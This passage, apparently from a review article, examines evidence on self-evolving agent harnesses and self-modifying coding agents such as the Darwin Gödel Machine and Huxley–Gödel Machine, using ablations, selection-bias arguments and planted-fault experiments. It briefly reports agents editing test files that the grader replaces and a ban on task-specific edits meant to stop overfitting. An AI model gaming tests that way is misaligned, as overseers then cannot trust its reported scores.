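The rule's advantage over always using the second revision is less certain. It is 1.72 points, but when Lehmann and Vahdati left out one development game at a time, the interval included zero in four of the five cases. They also devised the rule after seeing the held-out results. In the only three lineages run later, the advantage was 0.08 points, although those harnesses scored above 90 and had little room to improve. The versions it chose also cost more to run, at $9.15 per game compared with $7.57.

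### Explaining gains after the fact

To look for what the successful revisions had in common, Lehmann and Vahdati had GPT-5.6 Sol classify each of the 54 revisions twice from its records, without being told which model had made it or how the score had changed. This blinding matters because anyone who knows that a revision failed can easily find signs of carelessness in it. In all 54 cases, the model that made the revision had examined the evidence, aimed at a documented problem and produced code that passed its checks, so these habits can't explain why some revisions did better than others.

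The results provide only weak evidence that repeated repairs hurt scores by piling up hasty fixes. In 36 revisions, the model made its change, looked at the result and stopped, and held-out scores rose by 2.48 points on average. In the other 18, the model responded to a result with further action, such as another edit or a reversal, and scores fell by 0.76 points on average. The interval for this 3.24-point difference included zero, and the association disappeared under a second rule for classifying the revisions.

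For this check, Lehmann and Vahdati wrote a script that classified the revisions by fixed rules, which they chose before looking at the earlier labels. The script agreed with the earlier labels in 46 of 54 cases, but its labels put the revisions with further action ahead by 0.48 points. The original pattern had come from seven revisions that the language model counted as involving further action and the script did not. Their scores had fallen by 5.38 points on average. A finding can depend on which cases the coding rule includes, even when blinding keeps the results from influencing the labels.

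A better test would be an experiment in which the researcher lets the model make its first change, then decides at random whether it may continue. Any systematic difference in held-out scores would come from the further work rather than from the kinds of problem that lead a model to keep working.

### New tasks from the same benchmark or another one

Coding benchmarks have enough tasks for a more precise test. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks to guide the edits and kept the other 450 for evaluation. Its system, HarnessCompass, forbids edits that refer to a particular task, test or private part of a project's code. Each edit must also be expected to help with a task from an unfamiliar library. The system asks the agent what it found hard about using the harness and checks the answers against the execution records. It develops code and written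 guidance separately, then merges the useful parts.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added these features in stages and compared the results with Agentic Harness Engineering, using GPT-5.4 throughout:

| Harness | 50 search tasks | 450 unseen tasks | Adaptation gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% | 51.6% | – |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 63.0% | 54.7% | 5.9 |
| Ban on task-specific edits | 62.0% | 58.4% | 1.2 |
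| Ban and agent's comments | 66.0% | 55.8% | 7.8 |
| Full HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% | 3.2 |

Adding the agent's comments raised the search score by 4 points but lowered the score on unseen tasks by 2.6, so the search score alone would have been misleading. Neither change is certain, since 4 points is only two of the 50 tasks, and a difference on 450 tasks has a standard error of 1.6 to 2.2 points at the flip rates in earlier studies (11.5% to 22%). The full system's gain of 8.8 points on unseen tasks is well beyond noise. The table is an ablation of the method, so it doesn't show the effect of any particular edit.

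The unseen tasks also come from the same twelve software projects as the search tasks, and nearly half of the benchmark's tasks are from Django. The result shows that the harness helps with new tasks in mostly familiar projects. A stricter test would try the harness on projects that were left out of the search entirely.

On Terminal-Bench, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* found no such benefit. Scores on separate tasks changed by +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points. Lin, Liu and colleagues evolved a harness on TerminalBench-2 and then tested it on a different benchmark, using all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The share solved rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, a gain of two tasks. Four more Django tasks passed, but four fewer passed across three smaller projects. The standard error is about 2 points, so the true effect could be slightly positive or negative, but it is very unlikely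 to match the 7.3 points gained on TerminalBench-2. The evolved harness used 12% fewer tokens, so an edit's effect on token use can carry over to another benchmark even when its effect on the score doesn't.

The original harnesses in these SWE-bench experiments were both little more than a shell and a short prompt, and both used GPT-5.4, but one solved 51.6% of tasks and the other 75.2%. A likely reason for the gap is that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues turned the model's extended reasoning off, while Lin, Liu and colleagues set it to high. Some of HarnessCompass's edits may therefore make the agent run checks it would run anyway with reasoning on. Rerunning both of its harnesses with reasoning on would show how much of the 8.8 points remains.

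Another approach is to use more varied search tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every batch of search tasks from five benchmarks and tests the result on five others. This makes the search less likely to keep an edit that helps on one kind of task but hurts on another.

### The same harness with another model

Lin, Liu and colleagues also ran their evolved harness with other models, without changing it further. All five comparisons showed gains, including 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 6.3 for Qwen-3.6-Plus and 5.1 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. If the harness made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 32 times.

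The other two comparisons used GPT-5.4 itself, with less and with more reasoning than during the search. Both gains were 2.3 points, compared with 7.3 at the original reasoning level. Lin, Liu and colleagues suggest that the search had fitted the harness's step budget and time limit to that level. With more reasoning, more attempts ran out of time and counted as failures. Giving both harnesses a longer time limit would test this explanation. Noise could also account for much of the 5-point difference, which amounts to between four and five tasks.

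All five comparisons used the 89 tasks that had guided the edits. They show that the harness doesn't depend on one model, but they don't show that it works on other tasks, because a rule that suits those 89 tasks could help any model on them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues changed both the model and the tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the HarnessCompass harness raised the score on the 450 unseen tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%. The 3.4-point gain is less than half of GPT-5.4's and about 1.5 to 2 standard errors above zero.

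In the ARC-AGI-3 study, Lehmann and Vahdati took the three lineages that GPT-5.6 Sol had built at high reasoning effort and had two weaker models, Terra and Luna, play the games through them. With Sol as the player, the two revisions had changed the three lineages' scores by +33.18, −15.18 and −10.70 points. With the weaker players, the changes ranged from −5.51 to +8.20 points. Both the benefit and the harm mostly disappeared, probably because Terra and Luna played too badly for the harness to matter much. Lehmann and Vahdati ran each combination only once.

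A model's ability to write good edits is also separate from its ability to benefit from them. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, had seven models write edits for the same three agents. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst editors differed by at most 3.1 points. Edits by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, helped about as much as those by Claude Opus 4.6. The model that used the edits made a much larger difference:

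| Model using the edits | SWE-bench: original score | SWE-bench: gain | SkillsBench: original score | SkillsBench: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 0.0% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 4.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 0.0% | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 5.8% | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 24.4% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 25.6% | 5.8 |

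Each figure is a model's best gain from three editors' edits, so selection bias inflates it. If the editors were equally good, the best of three noisy results would lie 0.85 standard deviations above the average. The gains of 2 to 3 points may therefore be mostly luck, but those of 15 to 19 are too large to explain that way.

Lin, Wu and colleagues conclude that models of middling ability benefit most. They attribute this to strong models having less room to improve and weak ones failing to use what the edits provide. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded at least one skill from its harness in only 25% of attempts, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6, and it often did not use the skills it loaded. The pattern is clear on SWE-bench but not on SkillsBench, where Qwen3-32B gained as much as Opus 4.6.

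### Which mistakes the harness prevents

A more specific explanation is that edits help when they prevent mistakes that a particular model makes on particular tasks. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) used the same procedure to evolve harnesses for eight programming languages and three models. For each language, it used twenty tasks to guide the edits and fifty others to test them. Most of the 24 language-model combinations improved, but none of the models gained on Python, and GPT-5-mini gained little in any language.

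Yang, Yang and colleagues wrote software to detect three avoidable mistakes: editing a test file that the grader later replaces, submitting code that doesn't compile, and submitting without running the relevant test. Code that didn't compile made up 70% of the detected mistakes in C++ but less than 10% in Go. A rule to compile before submitting could therefore help a lot in C++ but hardly at all in Go. Python had the lowest rate of detected mistakes, at 5.6%. GPT-5-mini also made few of them, although it was the weakest of the three models with a standard harness. It failed mostly because it couldn't find the faulty code or write a correct fix, and rules like this can't solve those problems. These results fit the explanation well, but Yang, Yang and colleagues identified the two exceptions only after seeing the results.

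They then moved harnesses between five programming languages, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout. A harness from another language beat the minimal one in 18 of 20 pairings and on average kept 63% of the gain from the language's own harness. The worst result came from using the JavaScript harness on TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checks. The score fell 2.3 times as much as TypeScript's own harness had raised it.

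Their explanation is that the JavaScript harness tells the agent to run the failing test but not to compile the code. In C++, running the test compiles the program anyway. In TypeScript, many test tools skip the type checks that the grader performs, so a patch can pass the agent's test and still fail. If the explanation is right, adding one instruction to run the type checker should remove most of the loss. Until someone tests this, it remains one plausible explanation for a result that comes from a single search per language.

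### Edits to training code at a larger scale

Researchers usually test edits to training code on small models and short runs, then want to use them on larger models and longer runs. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported testing whether such edits carry over. He used autoresearch, a loop in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model. Each version of the code trains the model for five minutes, and the agent keeps an edit if it lowers the model's error in predicting unseen text.

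According to Blockchain News' *Karpathy's Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* (2026), the agent tried about 700 edits on a 12-layer model and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy applied them together to a 24-layer model, and the training time to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that a second round reduced the time to 1.65 hours. For that round, he had told the agent to look for ideas in another project, and some of the changes that helped were new architecture code, not just different settings.

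This is a demanding test, because the model was larger, the training was longer and the measure was different from the one used to guide the search. The result suggests that the edits' combined benefit did not come only from luck or from the five-minute limit, but it doesn't show which edits still helped at the larger size. Removing each of the 20 edits in turn would take about 36 hours of training for one random seed, and detecting small effects would require several seeds.

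Some of the edits that such a loop keeps are probably lucky. If it compares each new score with the best so far, useless edits will set a record by chance about 4 times in 83 attempts and 6 times in 700. Garry's List shows the log of one autoresearch run that kept 15 of 83 edits. That is too many for luck alone, but a few of the 15 could still be useless. Retraining with and without each edit on new seeds would help identify them.

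Other edits may help only because of the time limit. One edit in that log halved the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each update, from 524,000 to 262,000 tokens, so that more updates fit into five minutes. A model that has barely begun to learn may benefit from more updates, while a longer run may do better with the larger batch. The New Guard describes another user's 127 autoresearch experiments on a laptop's graphics processor, in which the only edits that helped were those that made the model faster. A slower machine completes fewer updates in five minutes, so the same loop can favour different edits on different hardware. An experimenter can test whether an edit's benefit depends on the limit by training with and without the edit for five minutes, thirty minutes and two hours, and checking whether the gain shrinks or reverses.

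## Judging a long series of self-modifications

When an agent rewrites itself dozens of times, each modification changes the agent that makes the next one. The final score can rise because the edits fix the problems that prompted them, because the system tries many edits and builds on the ones that happen to work, or because the agent gets better at editing. Telling these explanations apart requires records of every version, including the failed ones. Such records are public for six runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, so other researchers can check what happened.

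### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered such proofs impossible in practice, so their system tests each rewrite on a benchmark instead. The system started with a simple coding agent that could run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, and only its harness changed.

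The system made one new agent in each of 80 iterations. It first picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Another model, OpenAI's o1, usually read the parent's log of a failed task and proposed a general improvement. The parent then made that change to its own code. If the child could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored below its parent. Each child attempted 10 tasks, and those that did well enough attempted 50 more. A child that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two went on to a set of 200.

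The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to this weight, where s is the share of tasks it solved and c is its number of working children:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c)

An agent that solves half of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the system is about equally likely to pick either agent. The system therefore favours strong agents but keeps picking agents with few children too.

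The best agent solved 50.0% of tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. Among other changes, it could edit part of a file without rewriting the rest. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. Extra attempts might have helped the original agent too, and selection bias probably inflates the 50.0%. But much of the gain must be real, because the same agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in the search, while the original scored 14.2%.

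To find out what drove the improvement, Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

They conclude that the system needs both self-improvement, in which improved agents do the editing, and open-ended exploration, in which the archive keeps many starting points. The no-archive version is weak evidence that exploration is needed, because it also removes selection. Every working child replaces its parent, however badly it scores. The version that always edits the best agent so far is a better test, because it selects strictly but never builds on weaker agents.

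Each of these SWE-bench results comes from one run, and a run of the full system takes about two weeks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the other versions vary as little, their Polyglot scores are too low to be due to chance, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

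### Whether modifications repaired the failures that prompted them

A system that learns from its failures should be especially likely to repair the ones it examines. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) tests this on the released logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which usually draws the task to examine at random from those the parent failed. The drawn task, or target, is therefore no easier on average than the parent's other failures. If the child repairs the target more often than the others, the failure must have influenced the edit.

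Rong He calls this advantage directedness. For one modification, it is:

d = (1 if the child solves the target, otherwise 0) − share of the parent's other failures that the child solves

Suppose the parent failed 40 tasks and the child solves 5 of them. If the choice of target had no influence on the edit, the probability that the target is among those 5 would be 5/40, or 12.5%. The sum of these probabilities over all modifications is the number of targets we would expect the children to repair by chance.

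In the six runs, 145 modifications each started from a failed task, the target, and produced a working child that later attempted that task. The children repaired 12 targets, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. They repaired 8.3% of targets and 11.6% of their parents' other failures, a difference with a 95% interval of −8.2 to +2.0 points. In the main SWE-bench run, the children repaired none of their 23 targets.

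An ordinary significance test can give misleading results here because earlier modifications affect which parents and failures come later. Rong He therefore used an e-value, which works like the balance of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at fair odds on each target being repaired. If the modifications have no directedness, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. With these data, the gambler would have ended with 15 cents.

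The test could have missed a small advantage. Rong He calculated that it had an 89% chance of detecting an extra 8 points in the targets' repair rate and a 72% chance of detecting an extra 6. Children were also not detectably better at fixing the parent's other failures in the target's programming language or software project.

The system's design may explain this result. The prompt for o1 asks for an improvement that isn't specific to the failed task, and the agent that writes the code sees only the proposal. Early in the main run, three failures from two software projects led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

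That proposal also shows that the test can't detect an improvement that helps equally with all tasks. Suppose better file editing gives the child a 25% chance of solving any task its parent failed. It will then repair 25% of targets and 25% of other failures, so its directedness is zero even though the edit is excellent. The result therefore shows only that the modifications had no detectable tendency to help more with the task that prompted them than with the rest. The edits could still have been useful and the diagnoses correct.

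### How selection can raise a score when the average edit does nothing

Of the 58 tasks, a typical modification in the main run repaired about 7 and broke about 6. The average change in score was +1.1 points over 39 modifications, with a standard error of about 1.2. The average was −0.7 points when the original agent made every edit, and +0.1 without the archive. None of these averages is clearly different from zero.

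Scores can still rise if individual modifications have large effects that cancel out on average. Rong He estimates that the true effects in the main run had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. The better of two random draws lies, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. If a search made two children at each step and continued from the truly better one, it would therefore gain about 3.6 points per step, or 29 points in eight steps. Unlike the apparent gains from selection bias, this gain is real, because the search keeps helpful edits and discards harmful ones.

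Rong He simulated the SWE-bench runs on this assumption. Each simulated modification had a true effect drawn from a distribution with a mean of zero. The spread of effects, the noise in the scores and the share of working children came from the logs, while the rules for choosing parents came from the system's code. After 2,000 simulations of each run, the highest scores were:

| Run | Observed | Simulated median | Middle 90% of simulations |
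|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Selection among edits with no average benefit could therefore produce scores like these, but the simulation doesn't show that this is what happened. Its settings came from the same runs it was meant to reproduce, so the match is not an independent prediction. The ranges are also wide enough that edits with a small average benefit could have produced the same scores.

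The run without an archive limits how large that benefit could have been, at least for agents near the original's level. That run did not select agents by score, and its agent began at 20% and never exceeded 23.3%. Rong He calculates that this would be unlikely if the average modification had raised the score by more than about half a percentage point.

The wide ranges also weaken the evidence from the SWE-bench ablations. In the simulation, identical runs of the full system often end more than 10 points apart by chance. The full system scored 11 points higher than the version in which the original agent makes every edit, but that gap is about one standard error, so one run of each can't show that self-editing caused it.

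### Producing more working children

In the SWE-bench logs, 49% of modifications produced an agent that worked at all when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent made every edit. Over 80 attempts, that gives about 39 candidates to select from instead of 26. The self-editing rate rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second, while the original agent's rate fell from 42% to 23%. A likely reason is that the original agent had trouble with code that had changed a lot since its own version.

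Self-editing alone may not be enough, though. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that only 32.5% of attempts produced a working agent in the run without an archive, where the agents also edited themselves. Rong He did not find that better agents made better edits, since the change in score in the main run did not increase with the parent's score. Self-editing may therefore have helped by supplying more candidates rather than better ones.

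Because so many attempts fail, comparing only the attempts that succeed can be misleading. The system sometimes replaced the failed task with a goal written by its developers, such as keeping the agent from exceeding the amount of text its model can read. Every working child with this goal that was tested on at least 50 tasks exceeded the limit less often than its parent. But only 18% of attempts with the goal produced a working child tested on that many tasks, compared with 40% of other attempts. Counting every attempt, Rong He found that those with the goal were only 3 percentage points more likely to produce a working child with fewer overruns, a difference that could easily be luck.

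### Planting a known fault

The logs can't show whether an agent would repair its targets under better conditions, so Rong He also ran experiments with known faults. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short set of instructions called a playbook. The model then received one of its failures with the correct answer and rewrote the playbook. One version of the playbook was clean, and another had three bad rules planted in it: round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, write counts in words, and use the wrong wording for answers about navigation. The model followed the first two rules but not the third.

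| | Clean playbook | Playbook with planted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Score before rewriting | 79.4% | 53.3% |
| Targets repaired | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Other failures repaired | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Average number of failures repaired | 10 of 37 | 21 of 84 |
| Average number of correct answers broken | 44 of 143 | 11 of 96 |
| Average change in score | −19.0 points | +5.4 points |

Both versions show clear directedness, so the test can detect it when it exists. But repairing the target did not improve the clean playbook, because the rewrites broke four times as many answers as they fixed. More than half of the broken answers failed on form rather than content. The model had often rewritten the instruction to keep its reasoning short and end with "Answer:", so its responses ran past the length limit or gave the answer in another format. Allowing longer responses and other formats reduced the loss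 from 19.0 points to 9.8.

The planted rules also show that a diagnosis can name the right rule and still get the cause backwards. The model usually identified the rounding rule as a cause of errors and restricted it. The rule about counts led the model to answer "five" when the correct answer was "5". Of 12 diagnoses of such failures, six attributed the failure to the model not following the rule, when it had followed it. None of the 12 rewrites fixed the problem, and two made the rule stricter. In a change manifest, a wrong diagnosis of this kind would look specific and well supported.

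The instruction to keep the answer format might have discouraged the model from removing the rule. But when Rong He explicitly allowed such changes, only one of 11 rewrites solved the problem.

### A study planned in advance

For a second study, Rong He wrote three hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting the data. The study added another small model, Phi-4-mini, and scored each rewrite on 240 held-out questions. The models could no longer change the instructions about answer format. For each target failure, a model received either that failure or a different one, so any difference in how often it repaired the target came from which failure it received.

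Qwen3-4B repaired the target failure 20.0 points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing another from the same category. For Phi-4-mini the difference was 6.7 points, and its interval included zero. Limiting the rewrite to one section of the playbook was supposed to protect correct answers, but it reduced the share of correct answers broken by only 0.6 points for Qwen3-4B and increased it by 2.4 points for Phi-4-mini. Neither model's results supported the last hypothesis, that relevant feedback would raise held-out scores more when rewrites were limited in this way.

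Protecting the answer format probably prevented much of the earlier damage. With the format protected, rewrites of the clean playbook lowered Qwen3-4B's held-out score by only 0.2 to 1.0 points on average, although the two studies differed in other ways.

Rong He also tested an agent that answers questions about a shop's database by writing short programs, after planting three bugs in the functions those programs use. Showing the editor another failure of the same kind helped as much as showing it the target failure, because the two usually had the same cause. Showing it a failure of a different kind helped much less. The feedback clearly guided the edits, but a test that compared the target only with similar failures would have found no directedness.

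Longer series of edits gave similar results. Rong He ran loops of eight rewrites with Qwen3-4B, keeping each rewrite unless it lowered the score on a separate set of questions. When the starting playbook contained the planted rounding rule, the loops gained 13 to 15 points on held-out questions by removing it. GEPA, an established method for improving prompts, gained about the same. When the starting playbook was clean, none of the methods gained more than 0.6 points on average. In these experiments, whether the playbook had a repairable fault seemed to matter more than the editing method, but the playbooks with planted faults also had more room to improve.

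### Effects on descendants

A modification can lower the score now and still lead to better agents later. For example, a new editing tool might confuse the agent until a later edit explains how to use it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, two of the best agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A system that always edits its best agent so far would not have built on either of them. But this rule can also work. The system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) follows it, and its score rose from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks.

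If a modification lowers an agent's score but the agent's descendants do well, that doesn't show the modification helped. The lower score may have been noise, or the descendants may have succeeded despite the modification. The modification's effect on descendants is the expected score of the best agent reached after a given number of further modifications starting from the modified agent, minus the expected score of the best agent reached after the same number starting from its parent.

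Measuring this requires restarting the search from both agents many times. If final scores vary as much as in Rong He's simulation of the full system, with a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, reliably detecting a 5-point effect would take about 45 searches from each agent. That is impractical when a search takes two weeks, but feasible for small agents or short searches.

### The Huxley–Gödel Machine

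Another system tries to estimate an agent's value for future modifications while the search is still running. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, call an agent and all its descendants a clade, a term from biology. They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity as the expected score of the agent that the search would eventually choose from its clade. Since nobody knows this in advance, the system estimates it from the test results so far:

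estimate = tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent A has passed 8 of 20 tasks and its descendants have passed 30 of 50, so its estimate is 38/70, or 54%. Agent B has passed 10 of 20 and its descendants have passed 16 of 50, so its estimate is 26/70, or 37%. A rule based on the agents' own scores would rank B higher, while the Huxley–Gödel Machine ranks A higher.

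To choose which agent to modify, it draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near that agent's estimate, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when an agent has few results, and the agent with the highest estimate is not always picked. It also tests agents on one task at a time and gives more tests to those that do well, so strong descendants count for more in the estimate.

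Wang and colleagues checked how well three measures matched the score of each agent's best descendant. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.778 for their own estimate, 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure and 0.444 for that of Robeyns and colleagues. The last two measures both use the agent's own score. To avoid predicting a result from itself, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the branch that contained its best descendant.

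These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the three figures are 0.512, 0.406 and 0.444, so the advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller. On Polyglot, the clade estimate did clearly better with or without the weighting. Each system's figures also seem to come from a different search, so differences between the searches may have affected the results. The evidence is also weaker than the number of agents suggests, because clades overlap and a parent and child often have the same best descendant.

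The Huxley–Gödel Machine started from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks and reached 56.7% after 800 task attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, and the system of Robeyns and colleagues reached 50.0% after getting stuck on a repeated error. These scores correspond to 34, 32 and 30 tasks, which are too close to establish a ranking. The difference in computation was larger. The Huxley–Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, but some of the reduction came from running tests and modifications in parallel.

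Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to every agent's true clade-metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that every modification uses the same amount of resources, and that the Gödel machine's proofs use none. It also requires the true values, while the real system has only estimates. A clade with one excellent agent and twenty poor ones can have a low estimate, even though the search needs only the excellent one.

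A new child has no descendants, so the measure cannot judge the edit that produced it. Darzi, Balija and He (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* that before any tests, the system's random draw has the same distribution whatever the edit was. They ran the Huxley–Gödel Machine's selection rule twelve times per setting, along with a rule that favours edits to high-scoring parents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on held-out Polyglot tasks, the Huxley–Gödel rule averaged 64.0% and the other rule 60.4%, up from 57.4% at the start. The difference is about two standard errors, but the search using the Huxley–Gödel rule tested 144 children, while the other tested 24 and used much of its budget on preliminary experiments. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of choosing parents by their descendants.

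Better evidence for each edit may matter as much as the choice of parent. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can show the editor the records of two tasks, or of two agents attempting the same task, instead of a single failure. It raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley–Gödel Machine reached 77.9% from the same starting agent with the same number of tests. This fits Rong He's finding that edits help most when several failures have a common cause. However, Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs.

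### Whether the agent became a better editor

An agent's successful descendants don't prove that it is good at making improvements. They inherit its code, so a strong agent will tend to have strong descendants even if none of its edits help. Chen and colleagues, who examined 90 studies of recursive self-improvement, show that watching a single lineage can't separate skill at editing from inherited strength, because each version of the editor works only on its own version of the program, so the editor and the program change together.

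In one example, any editor can improve program A by 0.1 and program B by 0.8. If an early editor works on A and a later one works on B, the later editor looks much better although the two are equally good. A swap test avoids this problem by giving both editors the same starting program and the same budget, then comparing the programs they produce. Chen and colleagues describe one such test, in which an updated editor improved a program by 7.2 points and the original editor improved it by 4.9.

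The Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation with a fixed editor measures the benefit of letting the editor change over a whole run. It isn't a swap test, because the two runs soon had different programs to edit. *Hyperagents* (2026), which covers the system's successor, describes how agents added code to track their own performance and store what they had learned, and concludes that the system was improving its ability to improve. But when the developers moved the evolved editor to new tasks, they also moved the evolved task-solving agent, so Chen and colleagues do not count the experiment as a swap test.

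The choice of score also matters. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), *Hyperagents* holds an editor fixed while it produces several children, picks the best child on one set of tasks, and measures the editor by that child's score on another set. Using separate tasks removes selection bias, but the result still depends on one child. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) instead averages the scores of all 40 generations in a run, including those that solve nothing. In the median run, this average was 17.0% for the *Hyperagents* method and 29.5% for a version that predicts the effects of edits before making them.

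Chen and colleagues found that 26 studies in the survey claim a better editor. Of these, 23 make some related comparison, but only four use the same starting program and a matched budget. Only 20 of the 90 studies ran their full loop at least twice and tested the results independently.
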